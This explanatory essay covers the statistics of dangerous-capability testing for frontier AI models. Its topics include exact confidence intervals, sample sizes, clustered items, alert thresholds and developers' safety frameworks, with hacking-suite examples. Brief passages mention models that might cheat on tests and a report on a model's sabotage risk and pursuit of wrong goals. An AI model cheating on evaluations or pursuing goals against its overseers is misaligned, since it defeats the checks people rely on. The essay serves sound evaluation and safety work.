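A confidence interval gives the range of success probabilities that fit a result reasonably well. The exact version for pass/fail results, the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes straight from the binomial distribution. For $k$ successes, its 95% limits solve

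$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ successes} \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(\text{at most } k \text{ successes} \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

For 3 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence limits on the success rate are 7% and 65%. A score of 30% could therefore come from a model that rarely finishes the attack or from one that usually does.

A score of zero has no lower limit to find, so testers can put the whole 5% risk of error at the top. A model fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

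$$p_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, the upper limit on its success rate is 26%, so it might still succeed about one time in four. Ruling out a success rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

Comparing two scores from so few attempts is harder still. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version finished 6. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally good and chance alone divided the nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time. Even the change from 0 of 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 3 of 10 for the first Mythos Preview has a p-value of 0.21, so the best evidence of a real difference between those models is how far they got in their attempts. If one model scores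 0 of 10, the next would have to succeed in at least 5 of 10 attempts to bring the p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05.

Testers can calculate in advance how many attempts they need. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with $\bar p$ as the average of the two, the number of attempts per model is roughly

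$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from 10% to 30% takes about 62 independent attempts per model, or about 72 with Fisher's stricter test. With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test would detect that rise only about 6% of the time, so a tester who finds no significant difference has learned almost nothing about whether the success rate tripled.

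### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Many published error bars use an approximation instead of the exact interval. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises testers to report the standard error beside every score and to use 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% interval. This approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

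Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that this works badly for suites with fewer than a few hundred items. The worst case is a score of zero. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as though ten failures had proved that the model could never succeed. Other methods avoid this:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 10 | 95% interval for 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
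| Bell-curve shortcut | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% |

(The Clopper–Pearson limit for 0 of 10 is 31% here instead of 26% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error at the top.)

Bowyer and colleagues compared such methods on simulated tests with known true success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 tests of each size. Even with 100 items, the shortcut's 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary.

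That advice needs adjusting for hazardous tasks, where the first success rates that matter are close to zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all ten attempts 99% of the time, and the Bayesian interval in the table, which starts at 0.2%, would then exclude that rate. The simulations would seldom reveal this problem because few of the simulated rates were that low. Reporting only an upper limit avoids it.

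A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous success rate can accept the extra width of the exact methods, which makes the upper limit somewhat too high. The extra width is a bigger problem when the tester is looking for signs of a rise, because it makes a real rise easier to miss.

### More attempts or more items

Most suites contain several items, so a model may score well because the testers happened to choose items that suit it or because it had lucky attempts. Running the same items again reduces only the second kind of luck.

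Miller separates the two by imagining that testers drew their items at random from a much larger set of possible items. Suppose that a suite has $n$ items, that the model's success probability on an item is $x$, and that it makes $K$ attempts at each. The variance of the suite score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{average of } x(1-x)}{K}\right)$$

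$\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much success probabilities differ from item to item. More attempts leave that term unchanged.

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three models that would each average 50% on a 20-item suite.

| The model's success on the items | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always solved, half never | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
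| Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Every item solved half the time | 11.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

In the first row, ten attempts per item would produce 100 successes out of 200. An analyst who treated these as 200 independent results would calculate a standard error of 3.5 points. The real figure would still be 11, because the 180 repeat attempts would give the same results as the first attempt at each item.

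Tests of agents seem closer to the first row than the last. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time.

Miller advises against trying to save money by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in a model's output. At zero, a model gives much the same answer every time, so a single attempt at each question seems to be enough. But suppose that on a true-or-false test, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to zero then makes the model always right or always wrong on each question, which triples $\text{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 (the middle row of the table) to 1/4 (the top row).

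The best balance between items and attempts depends on their prices. For a fixed budget, the variance formula gives the lowest error when

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of an attempt}} \times \frac{\text{average of } x(1-x)}{\text{Var}(x)}}$$

Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. Suppose a hacking challenge costs the same to write and an attempt costs $85, which is what AISI paid for long attempts by two Claude models. If success probabilities are spread evenly, the best choice is about ten attempts per challenge. If the testers expect to use each challenge on ten models, its cost per model falls to $400 and the best choice is about three attempts.

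This calculation is for estimating an average score. To find out whether a model can ever complete a particular attack, a tester needs to run the model on that attack many times, and results on other items help little.

### When the suite is itself the target

Item sampling error arises only when testers draw conclusions about items outside the suite. If they are asking only about the items in the suite, $\text{Var}(x)$ drops out of the formula and only the random variation between attempts remains. AISI's network attack, for example, is a single item. Ten attempts estimate how often a model can take over that network, without any item sampling error, but reveal little about its chances on a different one. Item sampling error also doesn't apply to a rule that refers to the score on a named benchmark, because the rule concerns only that benchmark's items.

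In an intermediate case, testers draw $n$ items at random from a fixed pool of $N$ and care only about the pool. The item term is then multiplied by $1-n/N$. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that his predictions of how much scores would vary were off by 13% to 35% when he left out such corrections.

Anthropic's use of Cybench illustrates the difference. Cybench contains 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. If Anthropic had left out five at random, the correction would cut the item term to an eighth of its size. But challenges that are hard to set up may also be hard to solve, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

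Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench challenges on all ten attempts, so it can almost certainly solve them. Those 35 solved challenges give a lower limit of about 92% on its average success rate for hacking challenges of the same general kind. Treating the 350 attempts as independent would raise that limit to 99%, which is overconfident. Attackers won't confine themselves to the challenges in Cybench, so the 92% limit is usually the relevant one.

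### Items that come in families

A suite of 35 items may provide fewer than 35 independent pieces of evidence. Challenges from the same competition may share an author or rely on the same trick, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

The loss of information depends on the number of items in each cluster, $m$, and the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. This is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model's results on them are always identical. The number of independent items that would be equally informative is roughly

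$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ were 0.1 for challenges from the same competition, Anthropic's 35 Cybench challenges would give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Nobody knows the true value of $\rho$, and four competitions are too few to estimate it well.

Qiu measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a maths test that creates many versions of a problem from one template by changing details such as names and numbers. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much one model's score varied between sets. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave an estimate about as precise as 13 independent problems would.

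Ordinary 95% intervals didn't widen to reflect this. For the ten-template sets, they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one.

Such corrections need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried a related method, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters, on 40-task samples from SWE-bench Verified. When all 40 tasks came from one software project, the method's intervals never contained the true score, because a single project can't be used to estimate how much projects differ.

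Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier models' results. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of clustering for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the sample included at least two projects. This won't work for a suite of hazardous tasks on which every earlier model scored zero, because estimating $\rho$ requires some variation in the scores.

### Comparing two models on the same items

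Testers usually give successive models the same suite, and this can make comparisons more precise. If both models find the same items hard, an unlucky choice of items lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. With $s$ for a model's score on an item and $x$ for its success probability, the variance of the difference between models A and B is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A)+\text{Var}(s_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

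The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items.

Suppose an old model solves 5 of 20 items and a new one solves 11. Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of results as unrelated, gives a p-value of 0.11. But if the new model solved everything the old one did and six more, then their results differ on six items, all in the new model's favor. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen only about 3% of the time. If the new model instead gained eight items and lost two, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that lopsided would happen about 11% of the time. Testers therefore need to publish results for each item, or at least the number of items gained and lost.

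Pairing doesn't help with the comparison that matters most for sudden gains, where the old model never solves anything. Its success probability is zero on every item, so its results don't show which items are easier and have zero covariance with the new model's results.

Detecting small differences takes far more items than most hazardous suites have. In one of Miller's examples, testers need 969 questions for 80% power to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. (His example contains an arithmetic slip. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the differences is 1/12 rather than 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough.)

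Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied the same problem with real results from hundreds of models. They checked how often small subsets of large benchmarks put two models in the same order as the full benchmark, and looked for the smallest accuracy gap between the models at which the orders agreed at least 80% of the time. This standard is lenient, because a coin toss would give the right order half the time.

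With ten items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, most ways of choosing the items could order two models only if their scores were almost 15 points apart. Anchor Points, which picks items that represent groups of similar ones, reduced this gap to 6 points. With around 250 items, random selection did about as well as the more sophisticated methods, and all of them could order models about 2 points apart. Yauney and colleagues chose the items using results from as many as 300 earlier models. A suite of hazardous tasks has few such results, and if they are all zeros, they can't be used to identify the most informative items.

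### The size of current suites

The table lists some of the hazardous-capability suites whose sizes testers or news reports have given. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* describes AISI's collection of 95 hacking challenges, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's score on the expert-level tasks.

| Suite | Items | Attempts per item | Result | 95% interval |
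|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's hard hacking challenges, older set | 12 | – | Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 | 62% to 99.8% |
| Google's hard hacking challenges, newer set | 13 | – | Gemini 3 Pro solved none | 0% to 25% |
| Cybench, as run by Anthropic | 35 | 10 | Mythos Preview solved all | 90% to 100% |
| ExploitBench, most serious outcome | 41 | – | Kimi K3 never reached it | 0% to 9% |
| AISI's hacking challenges | 95 in all | Probably several | GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% at expert level | Roughly 50% to 90% |
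| AISI's network attack | 1 | 10 | First Mythos Preview finished 3 times | 7% to 65%, for this network |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | More than 100 | 6 | 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 to 40 hours |

A dash means you can't tell from the count of solved items how many times the model tried. METR published the interval in the last row. The other intervals come from the exact formula, with each item counted as one independent observation except in the single-item network attack. They ignore clustering, so some are probably too narrow.

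Estimating the interval for AISI's expert-level tasks takes some guesswork. Digital Watch reports pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate matches a whole number of passes out of 105, which suggests 105 attempts per model, perhaps five at each of 21 tasks or three at each of 35. If so, GPT-5.5 passed only three more attempts than Mythos Preview, far too few to establish which model was better.

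Calculating an interval is easy, but many testers don't do it. Luettgau and colleagues write that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also describes missing uncertainty estimates as part of the status quo.

Better statistics can't make up for a lack of test items. Hazardous suites have few items because experts have to write them and check that they are solvable. Bowyer and colleagues note that even FrontierMath, a harmless set of about 300 hard maths problems, took more than 60 mathematicians to create. Fewer people can write a realistic network attack or a virology protocol than a hard maths problem.

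Testers also have to keep many of these items secret, because a published item can end up in the next model's training data or help an attacker. They therefore can't invite the public to contribute items, as BIG-Bench did, and institutes have a harder time combining their suites.

Long tasks are expensive to write and to run. The page introducing *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of solving a single task at hundreds of dollars in some tests. Suites also become too easy as models improve, which has happened with AISI's longest cybersecurity tasks, and testers then have to write harder ones.

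Testers who can't add items can still choose how to distribute their attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding attempts until the interval narrows to a width chosen beforehand. Testers could then stop early on items with consistent results and make more attempts on the uncertain ones. This wouldn't reduce the error from having few items.

### When pooling helps

Evaluators can also learn more from a small suite by combining its results with related ones. Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups. The less data a group has, the further its estimate moves.

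Suppose that a model solves about 40% of hacking challenges on average, and that categories of challenge resemble one another closely enough for this average to be worth ten attempts of evidence about a new category. If the model then fails all five attempts in the new category, the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{0 + 0.4 \times 10}{5+10} \approx 27\%$$

After 50 straight failures, the estimate would be about 7%. Both estimates are more plausible than the raw score of zero if nobody had a reason to expect the new category to be harder.

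Partial pooling can mislead if the new category contains the step on which most attacks fail. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, most beginners grew cells but very few completed the harder tasks. Pulling a few results from a hard task towards the overall average would have made that task look easier than it was. Testers can include difficulty in the statistical model, as Luettgau and colleagues did for GAIA's three levels, but they have to know which items are hard before they see the results.

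Luettgau and colleagues also found that a model fitted their GAIA results better when it gave each task its own success probability than when it gave tasks of the same difficulty a shared one. A model with a shared probability would treat ten attempts at one task like single attempts at ten tasks, and so overstate how much evidence the repeated attempts provide.

Pooling results from successive versions of a model raises a similar problem. The two versions of Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 9 of 20 attempts combined, which narrows the interval to between 23% and 68%. Pooling is valid only if both versions had the same success rate, and a tester looking for a sudden gain is trying to find out whether they did.

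Testers can also combine evidence informally by checking whether several suites agree. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, and names four of them. If the models had been equally good, Mythos 5.1 would have led on all four of four independent tests about one time in 16, however small each test was. Large leads would make the evidence stronger than this figure suggests, but Anthropic may have named the tests with the clearest results, which would weaken it.

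One of Luettgau and colleagues' rules for comparing models is to treat two as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky in small suites. A model with 3 successes in 10 attempts has a Bayesian interval from 11% to 61%, which would contain the interval of a model with 500 successes in 1,000. But the first model's true success rate could be 15% or 60%. To show that two models are equally capable, a tester would need an interval for the difference between their success rates that excludes any difference large enough to matter.

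## What binary thresholds do with uncertain scores

To apply a capability threshold, a developer has to turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no, and either a small gain or luck can change the answer.

### A modest gain and a new verdict

Suppose that a hacking suite has 20 independent items and that a model makes one attempt at each. The developer considers a true success rate of 50% dangerous, so its rules require stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 10 items. A model with success probability $p$ reaches a line of $k$ items with probability

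$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{20-i}$$

| True success rate | Chance of solving at least 10 | Chance of solving at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 39% |
| 40% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 59% | 94% |
| 60% | 87% | 99% |

If the threshold is 10, a model with a true rate of 40% reaches it 24% of the time, and a successor with a true rate of 50% reaches it 59% of the time. There is a 44% chance that the successor reaches it and the older model doesn't. In that case, someone who saw only the verdicts might conclude that a dangerous ability had appeared in a single release. There is also a 10% chance that the weaker model reaches the threshold and the stronger one doesn't. Even two tests of the same 50% model, each with fresh items, would give different verdicts almost half the time.

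The threshold can also hide a large gain. If a model's true success rate is 5% and its successor's is 30%, both will score below the threshold about 95% of the time, even though the successor is six times as likely to solve an item. Outsiders can't see this change if the developer reports only that both models were below the threshold, rather than publishing their scores of, say, 1 and 6.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

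A developer can miss fewer dangerous models by setting the alert line below 10. Lowering it to 7 raises the chance that a 50% model triggers an alert from 59% to 94%. But it also raises the chance that a 30% model triggers one from 5% to 39%. Moving the line doesn't make the test more accurate, so the developer misses fewer dangerous models only by accepting more false alerts.

The right exchange depends on what each mistake costs. After a miss, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. After a false alarm, it may delay a useful model or block legitimate security work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every model is either dangerous, with a true rate of 50%, or safe, with a true rate of 30%. If $\pi$ is the share of models that are dangerous, then

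$$\text{expected cost} = \pi\,C_{\text{miss}}\,P(\text{miss}) + (1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}\,P(\text{false alarm})$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of the two mistakes. The developer minimizes this cost by raising the alarm at any score $k$ for which

$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(k \mid \text{safe})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

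The left side is the strength of the evidence. A dangerous model is 5.7 times as likely as a safe one to score 10, but less than half as likely to score 7. Raising the alarm at 7 can still make sense if missing a dangerous model would be bad enough. The table assumes that one model in ten is dangerous.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best line | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
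|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 59% | 2% |
| 10 times | 8 | 13% | 23% |
| 30 times | 7 | 6% | 39% |
| 100 times | 6 | 2% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 0.02% | 96% |

In the last row, the test hardly affects the decision. A developer that thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm might as well skip the test and apply the safeguards to every model, or write a larger suite. With 80 independent items and a threshold of 32, the miss and false-alarm rates would both be under 4%.

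Nobody knows the real value of $\pi$ or how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be, so a developer can't take its threshold from a table like this. But any threshold implies some view of these values. A developer that sets its threshold at 10 when it expects one model in ten to be dangerous is acting as though a miss were only about two to four times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend when the risk is a catastrophic attack.

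Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive by responding to an alert with a larger test instead of a delayed release. Suppose every model that scores 7 or more on the 20 items is then tested on 80 new ones, with the alert line at 32. Together, the two tests would miss about 8% of dangerous models and flag only 1% to 2% of safe ones, and most safe models would never need the expensive second test.

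Once models routinely cross an alert line, as they did on Google's cyber test, the developer needs a higher line or a harder suite.

### How often to test

The time between tests can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Suppose that a developer's best model starts with a 5% success rate and that its odds of solving an item double every month. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

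| Month | True success rate | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 17% | 3 |
| 3 | 30% | 6 |
| 4 | 46% | 9 |
| 5 | 63% | 13 |
| 6 | 77% | 15 |

A developer that tested every month would see a fast but orderly rise. One that tested only at the start and after six months would see scores of about 1 and then about 15.

The alert line would probably give no warning either. The true rate climbs from 35% (7 items) to the dangerous level of 50% in less than a month. If tests are six months apart and could fall at any point in the climb, the chance that one falls in that interval is only about 15%.

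Average progress may be slower than this. With the slope and doubling time used earlier for METR's time horizons, a 5% success rate would rise to only about 11% in six months. Testing every six months may therefore be acceptable for tracking average success over many tasks of similar length, but success on one particular attack can rise much faster.

A real jump causes a different problem, because there may be no intermediate model to test. Suppose the success rate stays at 10% until a week before the second test and then jumps to 80%. The model crosses the alert line and the capability threshold at the same time. The pass rate in Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles rose about as abruptly. Frequent tests of saved copies would have revealed the change sooner, but a pass/fail alert line would have left very little time to prepare.

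A jump is at least easy to detect once it has happened. A model with a true rate of 80% would reach the line at 10 more than 99.9% of the time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a more general account of such delays. They place models on a single scale of danger and assume that testers can rank their tests by the severity of danger each one detects. If a model's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

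$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where $r(u)$ measures how sensitive the tests are at danger level $u$. At the moment when a model reaches the threshold, the integral is zero and so is the chance of detection. If sensitivity is constant, the model has to overshoot the threshold by $0.69/r$ before testers have an even chance of noticing, and by about $3/r$ before the chance reaches 95%. Gradual progress therefore leaves a model slightly over the line for a while without anyone knowing.

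This model leaves out false alarms because it assumes a system always fails tests of dangers beyond its true level. It also requires testers to know how sensitive their tests are, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge is hard to judge. They recommend dividing investment between tests of the most severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do. The tests close to current abilities track gradual progress, and those of severe dangers limit how long a large leap could go unnoticed.

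Testing more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests a model with a true success rate of 30% every month on fresh items, with an alert line at 7, the chance of at least one false alarm within six months is 95%. With the line at 10, the chance is 26%. Frequent tests may therefore need either a stricter line or an inexpensive second test after each alarm.

The alert line also has to allow for the time a developer needs to prepare safeguards. In the example with monthly doubling, if preparation takes three months and tests are a month apart, the alert line has to be four doublings below the danger level, at odds of 1 to 16, or a success rate of about 6%. If tests are six months apart, it has to be nine doublings below, at a success rate of about 0.2%. A model at that level would score zero on the 20-item suite 96% of the time, so a pass/fail score couldn't provide the necessary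 warning.

### What the frameworks specify

Developers' published rules seldom include the numbers needed for such calculations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Eight companies scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception, since one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

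Seven of the 12 companies also earned 10% or less for specifying how often they would test. Naver, a South Korean company, scored much higher by committing to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The reviewers argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But they scored only whether companies had written commitments down, so a company could earn marks for a precise threshold that was far too high.

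European rules are more demanding. Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must judge risks against defined tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also use rigorous methods, such as simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The tiers must be measurable, and companies must decide in advance which levels of ability are unacceptable, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

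According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the Code also provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment just before release. The lighter evaluations could catch a rapid rise between releases if the trigger points are close enough together. But they are likely to use fewer items or attempts, so they may miss the small success rates that would give the earliest warning.

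Anthropic's experience illustrates how hard it is to quantify a safety margin. Its original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a capability threshold. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. It relied on rough predictions instead and considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Researchers dispute whether abilities improve this way. Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

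In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise buffer. The revised policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from more efficient training methods, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic said the earlier three-month limit had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

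Under the fourfold rule, a sixfold buffer would have guaranteed at least one assessment between the edge of the buffer and the threshold, if ability depended only on effective compute. Without a minimum buffer, a fourfold interval doesn't guarantee any warning. Anthropic's reason for the change was still fair, because a precise margin gives false comfort if the developer can't tell how far its model is from the threshold.

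Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) schedules public Risk Reports every three to six months. It also calls for a separate analysis when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Tying the analysis to a change in ability makes sense if progress is uneven, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

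OpenAI and Google have moved in different directions on intermediate levels. The first version of OpenAI's framework had four risk levels, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two. It defines High capability as the power to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the power to create unprecedented ones. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the discarded Low and Medium levels were useful because people could place a model on a scale between them, even if neither level led to any action.

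Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. This partly addresses a criticism in the review of 12 frameworks, where Google lost marks for having only one critical threshold in most domains. A lower level can work as an alert line only if the developer can measure when a model reaches it.

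### Experts in place of a cutoff

Developers can't safely test some capability thresholds directly. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A direct test would compare teams working on such a weapon with and without the model, which would itself be dangerous, so experts have to infer the answer from safer tests.

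Anthropic (2026) describes the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

Chance alone creates a similar zone on small suites. On the 20-item suite, a developer that accepts a 5% risk of error can conclude that the true success rate is below 50% only if the model scores 5 or less, and above 50% only if the model scores 15 or more. Scores from 6 to 14 are inconclusive, and a model with a true rate of 50% scores in that range 96% of the time. More items would narrow the range, but they wouldn't settle Anthropic's doubts about biology, which concern what test results imply about real weapons work.

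Anthropic has had similar trouble with its thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which its rules required a written case on the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals, but acknowledged that this judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the exact verdict mattered less.

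OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt over Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Under its rules, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can attack well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had just reviewed expert opinions and several days of test results, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the judgement was preliminary, and that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

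"Cannot rule out" is a much lower threshold than "has reached". On the 20-item suite, it would be equivalent to triggering safeguards at a score of 6 instead of 15. A model with a true success rate of 30% would score 6 or higher 58% of the time. The lower threshold makes sense when missing a dangerous capability would do great harm, but it also means that a weak test can trigger safeguards almost as easily as a strong model can.

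More testing strengthened the concern about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The 25 days since the first warning were enough to restrict access and run more tests, but left little time to develop new safeguards if the company hadn't already begun. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because of Astra.

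Expert judgement can take account of evidence that a score leaves out, such as whether a model cheated or failed at a step that a person could easily supply. But outsiders can't calculate its error rate without a record of many judgements and of what each model later proved able to do, and so far there are few such cases. Companies could begin to build that record by asking each expert for a probability before the discussion starts and publishing the range.

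### Finer scores, wider margins or direct tests

Researchers who think that scoring causes most sudden gains want developers to measure progress more finely. An alert threshold could then be set at a number of steps completed or at a small success rate estimated from many attempts. On AISI's network attack task, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. A threshold at that level would have given about two months' warning before AISI reported the first completed attacks by Claude Mythos Preview. However, that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and there might be no such warning if a model is stuck at one hard step.

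For those who believe that some gains are abrupt on any measure, the main remedy is a wider safety margin. Developers would act when models are less capable, test during training as well as before release, and prepare safeguards before any test shows a need for them. They also couldn't assume that repeating the same training would give the same result, since some runs can succeed and others fail when only the random seed differs. But a margin protects against a jump only if it is larger than the jump, and nobody knows how large the jump would be. For the most severe hazards, this reasoning supports applying safeguards to all models above a certain scale, which would place a considerable burden on legitimate users.

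If the pass/fail outcome is what matters, developers should test it as directly as they safely can. They might give an agent enough tokens to finish a complete attack, or run a trial in which some beginners work with the model and others work without it. These tests provide the best evidence of whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, but they make poor alert lines. The attack test gives no warning until a model can complete the attack, and the trial may take so long that its results describe an outdated model.

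The three recommendations suit different parts of the same decision. A fine-grained measure can trigger the alert, a direct test can inform the final verdict, and the margin allows time for testing and preparation. The disagreement matters most when money is short. A developer that expects smooth progress should spend more on extra attempts and partial credit, while one that expects jumps should spend more on preparing safeguards early, because additional measurement may never produce a warning.

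### Whether graded scores weaken a commitment

A common worry is that graded scores encourage people to argue over when to act. Under a rule to stop at 10, a model that scores 10 has reached the threshold. If a company reports that its model completed 61% of the steps in an attack, its managers can call for another test or decide that only 65% would be concerning. They would have this argument just before a release, when commercial pressure is strongest. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore says that testers must agree on thresholds when they design an evaluation rather than debate them once it has begun.

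Companies have already revised their thresholds as models approached them. According to the review of 12 frameworks, xAI removed its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while it assessed Astra. Such changes may reflect better knowledge, but outsiders have trouble telling whether they strengthen or weaken a framework.

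Even a binary threshold with a number in it doesn't prevent these arguments. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In April 2026 the company had to clarify whether this meant the progress of AI itself or the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the threshold again to decide whether AI would count as doubling progress if other factors had slowed the overall rate.

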